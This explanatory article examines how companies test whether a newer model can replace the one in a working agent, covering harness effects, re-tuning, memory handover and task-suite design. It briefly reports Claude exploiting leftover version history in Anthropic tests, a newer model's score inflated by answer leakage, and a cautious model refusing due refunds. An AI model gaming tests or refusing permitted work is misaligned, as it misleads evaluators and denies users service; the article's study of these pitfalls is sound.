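# Testing Whether a Newer AI Model Can Replace the One in a Working Agent

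## What replacing the model in a working agent involves

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to do a job in several steps, which can include reading a request, looking things up, calling other programs and acting on the results. Companies use agents for work such as answering customers or writing code. A company that runs an agent usually rents the model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and writes or buys the software around it. When a newer model comes out, the company has to decide whether to switch its agent to it. The current model is the incumbent, and the newer one is the candidate. Companies usually decide by giving both models the same test jobs and comparing the finished work.

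### The agent and the test

The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and a memory of earlier steps, and limits what it may do. A language model by itself only produces text. When that text contains a request to look up an order, for example, the harness runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. This loop repeats until the job ends or the agent hits a limit. A mistake at an early turn can spoil everything after it, and there can be many turns. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic on a service that passes requests to models from dozens of developers, found that in October 2026 agent-like users averaged 112 turns per conversation and used a tool in 80% of requests, compared with 6 turns and 1% for human-like users.

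Most of the vocabulary for testing such systems comes from Anthropic's January 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a suite is a collection of tasks. Each attempt at a task is a trial. Testers often run several trials because a model's output varies from run to run, and an agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. A grader scores the attempt and can be code, a person or another language model. One task can have several graders, each checking a different thing.

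The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including every tool call and its result. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A new model can improve the transcript without improving the outcome, for example by writing warmer closing messages while booking fewer flights.

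Anthropic uses "harness" for both the software that turns a model into an agent and the separate software that runs the tests. Here it always means the first. The guide points out that testing an agent means testing the model and this harness together.

### Why the question keeps coming back

The research organisation Epoch AI combines test results into an index of language models' capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company that wants the strongest model available therefore has to decide several times a year whether to replace its model. Models that don't take the lead are released far more often. OpenRouter counted about 1.8 new models a day added to its service in 2026, though few of them can have been serious candidates for any particular agent.

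Some companies act on these releases very quickly. Vercel, a web-infrastructure company, runs a gateway that sends its customers' requests to whichever developer's model they choose, and it publishes monthly figures on the traffic. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), 81% of the gateway's tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) in July 2026 ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months, and three in five at least a quarter. In November, Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reported that models had a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, with most traffic on models less than two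 months old.

These figures measure traffic, which can shift without anyone replacing a model. A team that launches a second product on a new model changes its mix of models even if its first product stays the same. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Vercel found that nearly all of its use was new demand and that use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly. High-volume workloads on the gateway use more than 30 different models on average, according to Vercel's first *AI Gateway Production Index*, so there is plenty of room for the mix to change. Gateway customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may well switch more than other companies do.

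Billing records suggest that companies replace models more slowly. Willison (2026) reproduces a breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models from Ramp, a company-card provider that draws on the bills of 70,000 businesses. Businesses still spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on Sonnet 5. They spent four times as much on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.7, but more on the newer Opus 4.8 than on either. Evidently some companies skip releases and others keep the same model for quite a while.

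A price change can lead a company to reconsider which model its agent uses. Marshall (2026) notes in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at 20% less than the version it replaced. Such differences matter for agents because they send so much text. In October, the average agent-like request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a human-like one. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July. Vercel calculated that it would have stayed flat if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the whole fall came from customers sending their work to cheaper models.

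In August it fell by a further 23.2%. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that nine in ten of the teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it that month, and that more of them moved to Opus 5, which costs roughly half as much per token, than to any other model. Companies also move to more expensive models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and two days after it reached the gateway in September it accounted for a third of all spending there on OpenAI's models. A test score showing that the work will not get noticeably worse could be enough for a company moving to a cheaper model, but a company paying double needs an improvement large enough to justify the price.

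Sometimes a company must replace a model because its developer is retiring it. On the cloud provider DigitalOcean, any request to a retired model returns a "not found" error. *The model release treadmill*, a blog post by the software vendor SoftwareSeni, reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and that Anthropic gave about 62 days' notice that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would end on 15 June. GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, part of the software company's documentation for its own developers, sets the due date for a replacement at least two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. With 62 days' notice, that leaves at most five to seven weeks to choose a candidate, test it and release it. Once the old model is retired, the company cannot return to it if the replacement disappoints. Governments can also interrupt supply. An export-control suspension made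 Claude Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks, until 1 July 2026.

### What happened when companies swapped

Changing the model on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and Vercel concludes that nothing locks a customer in. People who have changed the model inside a running product mostly describe a slower process. In October 2026 the trade publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those surveyed, 47% said that within the past year their company had put a different model into a live AI system without replacing the software around it.

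Of those, 70% said their engineers needed at least a few weeks for the work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost no effort. Performance was equal to the old model's or better for 55%. For the other 45%, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application around the model, or the company went back to the original. Together, these answers imply that at least a quarter of those whose companies swapped models saw equal or better performance, but only after weeks of work.

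Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with and that a new one "just maybe acts differently", so prompts and tools may need rework. He added that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, and that they are often wrong.

The survey is only a rough guide. VentureBeat asked about any production AI system, and some will have been simpler than agents. It did not ask why companies swapped models, whether the new model was cheaper, which parts they reworked or whether they used a gateway. The 45% also groups companies that kept the new model after some rework, such as a week of rewriting instructions, with companies that gave up on it.

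VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June round of the same series had 101 self-selected respondents, and says readers should take some of the findings as directional. In a sample of that size, 47% is about 47 people, and a share of 45% among those 47 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, without accounting for bias in who chose to answer. The figures are good evidence that trouble after a swap is common, but they are too imprecise to show whether it follows a third of swaps or more than half.

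Anthropic's guide says that teams without a test suite face weeks of testing whenever a more powerful model arrives, while teams with one can upgrade in days. The announcement for Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an online session it ran in July, says that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. Anthropic gives no count to support either claim, and it sells new models, so it has an interest in customers upgrading quickly. Still, the survey fits the second claim fairly well, because a company that could tell beforehand how a new model would perform in its product would seldom deploy it and then withdraw it.

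### From a test score to a decision

The following example is invented, as are any figures given for it later. An online shop runs a customer-support agent that handles refunds. The harness gives the model the shop's refund policy and four tools, which check a customer's identity, look up an order, issue a refund and pass the conversation to a human employee. A newer model, the candidate, has just come out, and the shop's engineers have a suite of 200 tasks to test it on before deciding whether it can replace the current model, the incumbent.

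Each task begins with a fresh copy of a test database, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer bought a kettle for $80 twelve days ago and wants the money back, and the policy allows refunds within 30 days. The trial succeeds if, at the end, the database holds exactly one refund of $80 for that order and the transcript shows that the agent checked the customer's identity before issuing it. A polite message promising a refund that the database does not contain is a failure. In another task the kettle is 45 days old, and the correct outcome is no refund, however hard the customer pleads. (Anthropic's guide sketches a similar refund task, which also caps the number of turns and has a language model judge whether the agent showed empathy.)

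The engineers run both models on all 200 tasks and count the successes. Suppose the candidate comes out ahead. The natural next step is an inference:

> The candidate scored higher on our suite, so it should replace the incumbent.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. It needs at least six further premises.

1. The engineers compared like with like. If they gave the candidate a longer time limit, or rewrote the instructions for it and left the incumbent with the old ones, the scores reflect those differences as well as the models.
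2. The tasks stand for the workload. A suite made up mostly of simple refunds reveals little about an agent whose real customers mostly turn up with partial returns and expired gift cards.
3. The grader measures success equally well for both models. A check that looks for one exact phrase will fail a model that says the same thing in other words.
4. The difference is not chance. Both models can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, and another 200 tasks from the same shop would have given somewhat different totals.
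5. The size and spread of the difference meet what the decision requires. A small gain may not pay for weeks of engineering. A larger one may hide a loss on the tasks where the right answer is to refuse, and those are the ones that cost the shop money.
6. The result carries over to live use. Real customers do things that a language model playing a customer does not, and the shop's real database has problems that the test copy lacks.

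Any one of these six premises can be false while the other five are true. For example, the engineers could run a fair comparison, with a sound grader and thousands of trials, on tasks that no customer has brought to the shop. If a premise is false, the candidate may still be the better model, but the score is no longer much of a reason to think so.

An engineer who distrusts this kind of testing might prefer to keep the current model. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform infrastructure engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, said at a VentureBeat event that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model". That is often sensible when nothing forces a change. But a team that keeps its current model because the newer one scored lower on the test suite is relying on the same six premises.

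## What is being compared: the model alone or the model with its harness

Suppose the shop's engineers change only the line of the refund agent's configuration that names the model, then run the suite again. This is a drop-in comparison. It may be unfair to the candidate even though both models get the same instructions, the same four tools and the same limits, because the engineers wrote those instructions while watching the incumbent make mistakes, and the candidate makes different ones. The engineers could instead run a comparison after re-tuning, in which they spend two weeks fitting the agent to the candidate and another two improving it for the incumbent, then compare the two agents. The two procedures measure different things, and sometimes they favour different models.

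*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, offers a convenient way to write this down. It treats an agent as a pair, a model and a harness. Let S(model, harness) be the success rate of a pair on the suite. Then:

> Drop-in difference = S(candidate, current harness) − S(incumbent, current harness)
>
> Re-tuned difference = S(candidate, harness tuned for it) − S(incumbent, harness tuned for it)

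Suppose the incumbent passes 82% of the shop's tasks in the current harness and the candidate passes 80%. After two weeks of tuning for each, the incumbent passes 85% and the candidate 90%. The drop-in difference is −2 points and the re-tuned difference is +5. Premise 1, that the engineers compared like with like, holds for both comparisons. It fails if they tune only the candidate and compare it with the untuned incumbent, a mistake teams can easily make. The difference is then +8 points, but the shop could have gained three of those points by tuning the incumbent.

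### How a drop-in comparison can mislead

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that judge search results. It describes the drop-in swap as common practice, based on the assumption that the newer model is better at everything. In its tests, even newer models with higher overall scores got some items wrong that their predecessors had got right.

The existing harness tends to favour the current model because people built it around that model's weaknesses. In the talk *Your Agent Evolved. Your Evals Didn't*, Bhatawdekar (2026), field CTO of the testing company Braintrust, gives the example of a model that was bad at choosing tools, so its engineers wrote code to choose for it. If a better model is put in the same harness, the code still chooses the tools, so the score can't reflect the model's better judgement.

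Prompts go out of date in the same way. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested five prompting techniques on older and newer versions of three model families. Elaborate prompts helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and sometimes made its results worse, though the newer Qwen model still gained a lot from some of them. These models are old, but a prompt written for an agent's current model could well become less helpful, or even harmful, with a newer one.

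In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research agents, most of the specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. A plain general-purpose agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, did better. A team that swapped GPT-5 into one of the agents that did worse would have concluded that it was a worse model than its predecessors.

Researchers have also begun to generate harnesses automatically, which allows a more direct test. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) built harnesses for agents that repair security flaws. The harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points compared with a basic harness. In *VERSE* (2026), ten harnesses evolved for one model gave another model almost no benefit on average. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as bad quoting in shell commands, carried over, but fixes for one model's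 quirks did not.

*Harness^2* (2026), however, refined a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash and then gave it unchanged to three other models, and all three improved. On coding tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points but Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 0.3, so changing only the harness shifted the gap between those two models by 17 points. An existing harness can easily favour one model over another, though not always the one it was built for.

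Ben Kus of Box also told Marshall that changing the harness will probably alter a company's results the most, and that the choice among current frontier models matters less because they are all very good. Box now tests models and harnesses together to find pairs that work.

Even a large harness effect can leave the difference between two models unchanged. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in either harness. The comparison depends on the harness when changing it shifts the two models' scores by different amounts, which statisticians call an interaction. In the same case, o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the difference between its score and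 each of the other two changed by nearly 14 points.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such interactions by running five models in each of four harnesses on three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by five tasks (7.94 points) in a harness called OpenHands, but lost by nineteen tasks (30.16 points) in PI, a sparser harness with four tools. With one counted run per task, chance could easily produce the five-task lead, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the nineteen-task deficit.

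The transcripts show how a harness's rules can affect a model's score. OpenHands stops a run when the same action keeps failing. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending a file edit with a required part missing. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after four such edits, when it had finished its design but written no code. The same design passed in two of the other harnesses. PI's shell puts no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the whole run. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell calls in PI.

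A company can't avoid the problem by using the model developer's own harness either. Anthropic's Claude Code gave Claude its best score on only two of the three sets of tasks, and OpenAI's Codex didn't give GPT its best score on any of them. But the model and harness don't always interact this strongly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the harness mainly affected the cost.

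### Three versions of Gemini in one harness

A newer version from the same developer can lose a drop-in comparison too. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional jobs, each divided into five levels that an agent must pass in order. It ran Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in the Hermes-Agent harness with the same configuration, tools, task order and rules for keeping memory. Each model did one full run with a single submission per level, and another in which it got feedback after a failure and could revise once.

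| Model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.00% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33% | 33.67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.17% | 30.67% |

The middle version did best in both settings. The margin is less reliable than it would be with 600 independent levels, because an agent that fails a level forfeits all the higher ones in that job, so a few early failures can lower its score a lot. With one submission, Gemini 3.7 passed the first level in 66 of the 120 jobs and Gemini 3.8 in 62. The team ran each model once in each setting.

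Hermes-Agent may also happen to suit Gemini 3.7. In another harness, OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 passed only 18.67% of levels with one submission, and that drop of almost seven points is larger than its lead over Gemini 3.8. The team didn't run Gemini 3.8 in OpenClaw. A company that runs Gemini 3.7 in Hermes-Agent on similar work has a decent reason to wait before switching to 3.8, but much less reason to believe that 3.8 is the weaker model.

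### How re-tuning can mislead

Re-tuning both agents takes away the incumbent's advantage, but the scores then depend on the amount and quality of work put into each agent. In *Reinforcement Building*, a harness built specially for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate by 32.2 points. An engineer who built such a harness for only one of two models would learn very little about how the models compare. Engineers who are excited about a new release will naturally try more prompts on it, and any gains from the extra attempts will look like the result of a better model. The obvious remedy is to fix the budget beforehand, in hours or number of versions tried, and to have the same people or the same optimising software work on both agents.

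The engineers should also tune on different tasks from those they use for scoring. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a production system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Prompts from an automatic optimiser did well on the basic test set, where the model made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often. The same prompts reduced accuracy on a second test set. Neither the automatic prompts nor the handwritten ones clearly beat the prompt written for the old model, so two weeks of re-tuning may bring no improvement.

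Giving both models equal extra time still leaves the incumbent with a head start, often of many months. That is appropriate for the shop's decision, because the shop has a certain amount of engineering time and wants to know which agent it would have after using it.

The head start is largest when a company has fine-tuned its model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Marshall reports Ren Zhang of PayPal as saying that the company has changed the model in an application "many times". Before releasing an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products, PayPal moved it to a smaller, faster model in internal testing and fine-tuned that model, which improved accuracy, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work needs a specialist team and has to start again with each new model. If a fine-tuned incumbent beats a candidate that hasn't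 been fine-tuned, the result mostly reflects the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the candidate as well makes the comparison fair, but the company will have to repeat that work at the next release.

### What happens to stored memory

Many agents keep a memory between conversations, and that memory is part of the harness. If the refund agent writes notes about returning customers, the candidate will inherit the incumbent's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested the effect of such a handover with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scripted 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Each model turned the histories into stored memory, then answered the questions from its own store and from the other's.

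When the memory consisted of facts in a fixed format (a subject, a relation and a value), changing which model had written it changed accuracy by only 0.04 of a point on average. With free-form notes, Llama scored 9.91 points higher using Qwen's notes than using its own, while Qwen scored 13.28 points lower using Llama's. These two effects nearly cancel when averaged, and Goyal and Ray's planned test for an average loss of more than five points found no such loss.

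Those figures compare each model with itself. A company deciding whether to switch needs to compare the candidate with the incumbent, which the same data allow:

| Switch | Incumbent with its own notes | Candidate with inherited notes | Candidate with its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen to Llama | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% |

A company moving from Llama to Qwen would immediately lose almost four points of accuracy and might well switch back. With notes that Qwen had written itself, the new agent would be nearly ten points ahead of the old one. For a move from Qwen to Llama, the drop-in comparison makes the candidate look better than it is. Llama does as well with Qwen's notes as Qwen did, so the swap appears to lose no accuracy, but accuracy would presumably fall as Llama's own notes filled the store.

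Most of the loss happens when a model writes the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered nothing, and no repair that used only the old notes reached 90% of the accuracy of fresh ones. When Goyal and Ray used the original histories, Qwen reached 90% in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit every time. A company can therefore run the re-tuned comparison properly only if it has kept the raw records and the candidate model can process them.

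An agent that searches old records usually also relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Goyal and Ray replaced one embedding model with its next version. Accuracy rose by 11.90 points when they converted all the records, but by only 4.96 when they converted half. No error appeared, because both versions produce lists of the same length. An engineer who changed the language model in the same week could easily attribute the result to the wrong change.

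The study used two small models and artificial histories, so the exact effect sizes are unlikely to hold for a switch between two frontier models. The reversal could still occur wherever one model writes noticeably better notes than the other.

### Which comparison fits which decision

A drop-in comparison suits a company that plans to change only the model. Companies often do this when their current model will be retired in five weeks, or when they are moving to a cheaper model and don't want to spend the savings on engineers. They need to know what customers will get on the day of the swap. If the agent has a memory that keeps growing, they also need to run the candidate long enough for it to write some of that memory itself.

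A comparison after re-tuning is useful for deciding where to put engineering effort next, such as whether to build on the candidate for the coming year or pay twice as much per token for it. Few teams could re-tune for every release, since most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that swapped a model needed weeks of work to make the change.

It makes sense to run the drop-in comparison first, because it only requires running the suite. Before rejecting the candidate over a bad result, the engineers should read the failures and sort them by likely cause. Malformed tool calls and runs that stopped early suggest a poor fit with the harness, which may be easy to fix. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, reports that adding another model from the same family required no changes to the harness, but adding one from a different family did. If the candidate was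 given the order, the date and the policy and still refunded the 45-day-old kettle, the model is more likely to be at fault, though a clearer instruction might still fix the problem.

What to compare also depends on who maintains the harness. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that tests in-car screens for Volvo. In the first, Volvo maintains everything, so its engineers must revise the prompts and control software with each generation of models. In the second, the vendor of a general-purpose harness does most of the adapting. That vendor may update the harness alongside the new model. A company using such a harness should then test both the candidate and the incumbent in the version it would run, to see how much of any change in performance came from the harness update.

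### A nine-point gain that mostly came from a defect

A candidate's win in a drop-in comparison looks like strong evidence because the harness was built for the model it would replace. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, who works on Anthropic's Applied AI team, nearly relied on such a result. The article is a write-up of Buleandra's talk, and Arize sells testing and monitoring tools.

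Buleandra was testing a newer model as an AI data analyst, an agent that answers questions by querying a database. The newer model beat its predecessor by nine points, which seemed enough to share with Anthropic's research team as evidence of a real gain in capability. Before sending the result, Buleandra opened the transcripts and noticed that the newer model often added LIMIT to its queries. In SQL, the language of most databases, LIMIT caps the number of rows a query returns. Adding it is a sensible way to keep a query manageable, but here it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

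Arize doesn't describe the defect, name the models or give the number of tasks. A harness that failed whenever a query returned too many rows would produce this pattern. Arize also doesn't say whether the defect was in the agent's own software or in the software that ran the test, which affects how to interpret the nine-point gain. If it was in the test software, customers would never have seen the gain. If it was in the agent's software, and the live product had it too, customers would have seen all nine points, but the company could have achieved much of that improvement by fixing the bug and keeping the old model.

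The coding-tool company Cursor found a similar effect when it reran SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, in a stricter harness that blocked ways for answers to leak to the model. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point, while the newer Opus 4.8's fell by 14.1. The standard harness had therefore inflated the newer model's score by over 13 points more than the older model's.

The total score doesn't show any of this. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a total move by a few percentage points and have no idea why. The two Google engineers recommend adding small checks on single actions. For example, the shop could count how often each model looks up the order before issuing a refund. If the two counts differ sharply, the shop's engineers know which transcripts to open first. They still have to read them, and in Buleandra's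 view "there's no replacement for this".

### What to hold fixed and what to record

The two kinds of comparison call for different controls.

| Setting | Drop-in comparison | Comparison after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and prompts | Identical | Tuned for each model with equal work |
| Tool definitions | Identical | Wording and grouping may differ, but not what the tools can do |
| Reasoning effort | The level the live agent would use | Chosen for each model under one cap on cost or time |
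| Token limits | Identical, with a count of runs that hit them | High enough that neither model often hits them |
| Retries and stopping rules | Identical | May differ within the same total time |
| Memory | A copy of the live store for both | Rebuilt by each model from the same records |
| Time limits and computing power | Identical | Identical |
| Model that answered | Logged for every request | Logged for every request |

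Identical settings can still affect the models differently. For example, a low cap on reply length restricts only the wordier model. In the set-up Li and colleagues used, OpenHands capped replies at 16,000 tokens by default, and they raised the cap to 128,000. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, is harder to equalise. Li and colleagues requested "high" everywhere but point out that the label may not produce the same amount of thinking in every harness, so the number of tokens each model used is worth recording as well.

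Computing power is on the list because Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points, on a set of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. If a team compares the incumbent's score from the spring with the candidate's score from the autumn, the difference may come from a change of servers. Running both models again, side by side, avoids this.

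Finally, the model named in the configuration may not be the one that answered. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's software screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Li and colleagues turned off such fallbacks, but a different DeepSeek model still handled the images in four tasks for one of their pairings. Goyal and Ray's software checked the name of the model being served before it let each run start.

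If the live service would reroute the same requests, a drop-in comparison should include the rerouted runs, because customers will get the same mixture of models. But the engineers need to know how many of the candidate's 200 tasks another model partly answered, especially if the candidate lost on those tasks.

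## Whether the test tasks stand for the real workload

The refund agent's suite has 200 tasks. Premise 2 requires that they stand for the real workload, and whether they do depends on where the engineers got them.

The tasks don't have to be exactly as hard as live work. The shop wants to know how much better or worse the candidate is, so the suite has to reproduce the difference between the models. If the engineers divide the shop's requests into types, and w is a type's share of all requests, then:

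> Difference on the real workload = the sum, over all types, of w × (candidate's success rate − incumbent's success rate)

A test suite can have the wrong proportion of each task type. It can also have the right proportions but include tasks that suit one model unusually well for their type. The second error is harder to notice because a list of the suite's contents looks correct.

### Drawing tasks from production records

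The most direct method is to sample past requests at random. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, did this for Sidekick, its assistant for merchants. According to Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, the team replaced curated test sets with samples of real merchant conversations, which at least three product experts labelled.

Cursor builds its suite from its own engineers' sessions. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies both a task and a solution the engineers accepted. Cursor refreshes the suite every few months, and the tasks now involve roughly twice as many files and lines of code as in the first version. If Cursor had kept the original suite, it would be testing models on much smaller jobs than its users now give them. Cursor also keeps its task descriptions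 short, because developers' requests are short. An engineer who tidies up a customer's message when writing a task may remove the difficulty that one model handles better than the other.

A recorded conversation can't serve as a task unchanged, because the customer's second message replied to something the incumbent wrote, and the candidate will write something else. Shopify therefore extracts the merchant's goal from the conversation and has a language model pursue that goal with each system under test. Recorded conversations also leave out requests that customers have stopped making because the current agent handles them badly.

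A random sample contains few examples of rare requests, some of which can be expensive. If the shop's policy forbids the refund in 5% of requests, a sample of 200 will have about ten of them. The engineers might reasonably include 50, but then they have to correct for this when they add up the results. Suppose they get these:

| Type of request | Share of live requests | Tasks in the suite | Incumbent passes | Candidate passes | Cost of one failure |
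|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 80% | 100 | 95 | 98 | $5 |
| Partial return or gift card | 15% | 50 | 45 | 45 | $5 |
| Refund the policy forbids | 5% | 50 | 46 | 40 | $80 |

The incumbent leads by 186 tasks to 183 in a plain count. When each task type is weighted by its share of live requests, the candidate leads by 95.9% to 94.1%. If the engineers also weight failures by cost, the incumbent's failures cost $595 per thousand requests and the candidate's cost $955. The engineers should therefore choose the weights before they see any results. Their decision rule could also rule out the switch if the candidate does worse on forbidden refunds, whatever the total.

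### Writing a task that both models can pass

To check a task for ambiguity, Anthropic's guide suggests asking whether two experts in the field, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed. In its example, a command-line task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looked in one particular place. A task like this can bias a comparison between two models as well as add noise, because one model may habitually save files where the grader looks and so win the task for a reason unrelated to ability.

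The guide also recommends writing a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be done. If a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

Some tasks should require the agent to do nothing. On a suite containing only valid refunds, a model that refunded everyone would score 100%. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app. It needed both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions Claude should answer from what it knows, such as who founded Apple. Including both kinds of task is especially useful when changing models. If the shop's instructions contain many warnings written to stop the current model from giving refunds too readily, a more cautious new model might refuse refunds that are due. A suite that tested only forbidden refunds would count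 that caution as an improvement.

Finally, every trial should start from a clean state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Suppose the incumbent refunds the $80 kettle and nobody resets the shop's database before the candidate runs. The candidate finds the order already refunded and rightly does nothing. The database holds exactly one refund of $80, so the candidate passes that check because of the incumbent's work.

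### Datadog's snapshots of past incidents

Recreating the conditions in which a large computer system failed last month is much harder than resetting a small database of orders. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had to do this to test Bits Investigation, an agent that looks for the causes of such failures. Barton writes in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* that the work began after a new feature improved one kind of investigation and quietly made others worse. Datadog's engineers tried testing each tool separately, but the agent's mistakes often came from how it combined several tools' results. They also tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems changed in the meantime and the monitoring data expired.

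Datadog settled on a two-part task, which it calls a label. One part, which the agent never sees, is the true cause of the incident, such as a program running out of memory and being shut down. The other is a snapshot of the signals available at the time, such as where to find the memory measurements, the logs and the record of recent software releases. The snapshot preserves the structure of these signals and the queries that lead to them rather than all the raw data. Each snapshot is isolated, so nothing from one incident can affect the investigation of another.

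Datadog's first snapshots held only the signals connected with the cause, so the agent did better on them than in real investigations, where it had to sort through unrelated errors. The engineers therefore widened the snapshots to include components that belonged to the same team or platform, or had similar names. They had to discard many of the early labels because the original data had expired. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of labels by 35%.

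If one model is much better than the other at ignoring irrelevant errors, a test suite without such errors won't reveal that difference.

Most labels now start from customers' feedback on an investigation, and Bits drafts the explanation of the cause. This cut the time people spent validating each label by more than 95% in a week. But the model being replaced may have helped write the reference answers, so a candidate that reached a different but sound diagnosis could be scored lower. Datadog compared the drafts with human judgements, and it sends drafts with low confidence scores to a person.

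The suite has grown to tens of thousands of scenarios, which the engineers can sort by technology, type of problem and difficulty. They run the full suite every week, and once it exposed a regression that had not appeared in a small subset. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the engineers tested it on the full suite within days and found that it improved some types of investigation and made others worse.

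### Old abilities and new ones

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test suite by how often the current agent passes. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it could do before, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate starts low. Once an agent passes a capability task reliably, the task can move to the regression suite.

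A regression suite is good at revealing what a replacement model does worse. If the candidate fails 12 of 100 tasks that the incumbent has passed every week for months, something has probably got worse, and the transcripts will help show what. If it passes all 100, the engineers learn that it can handle these tasks, but not whether it is better than the incumbent. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that accuracy can't distinguish between models when they all pass.

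People who run public benchmarks remove such tasks for that reason. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, removed from its version 4.0 every task that all the latest models solved five times out of five. A company should keep its easy tasks, because they may be most of its business and the next candidate could fail them. *How we build evals for Deep Agents*, from the software company LangChain, describes a workable compromise, which is to keep the tests that any model passes but leave them out of the score used to compare models.

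A capability suite can show that a candidate can do tasks the incumbent can't. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built longer tests. Datadog writes labels for tasks that Bits can't do yet. But a capability suite can reveal few losses, because the incumbent already fails most of the tasks in it.

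### Collecting the tasks the incumbent failed

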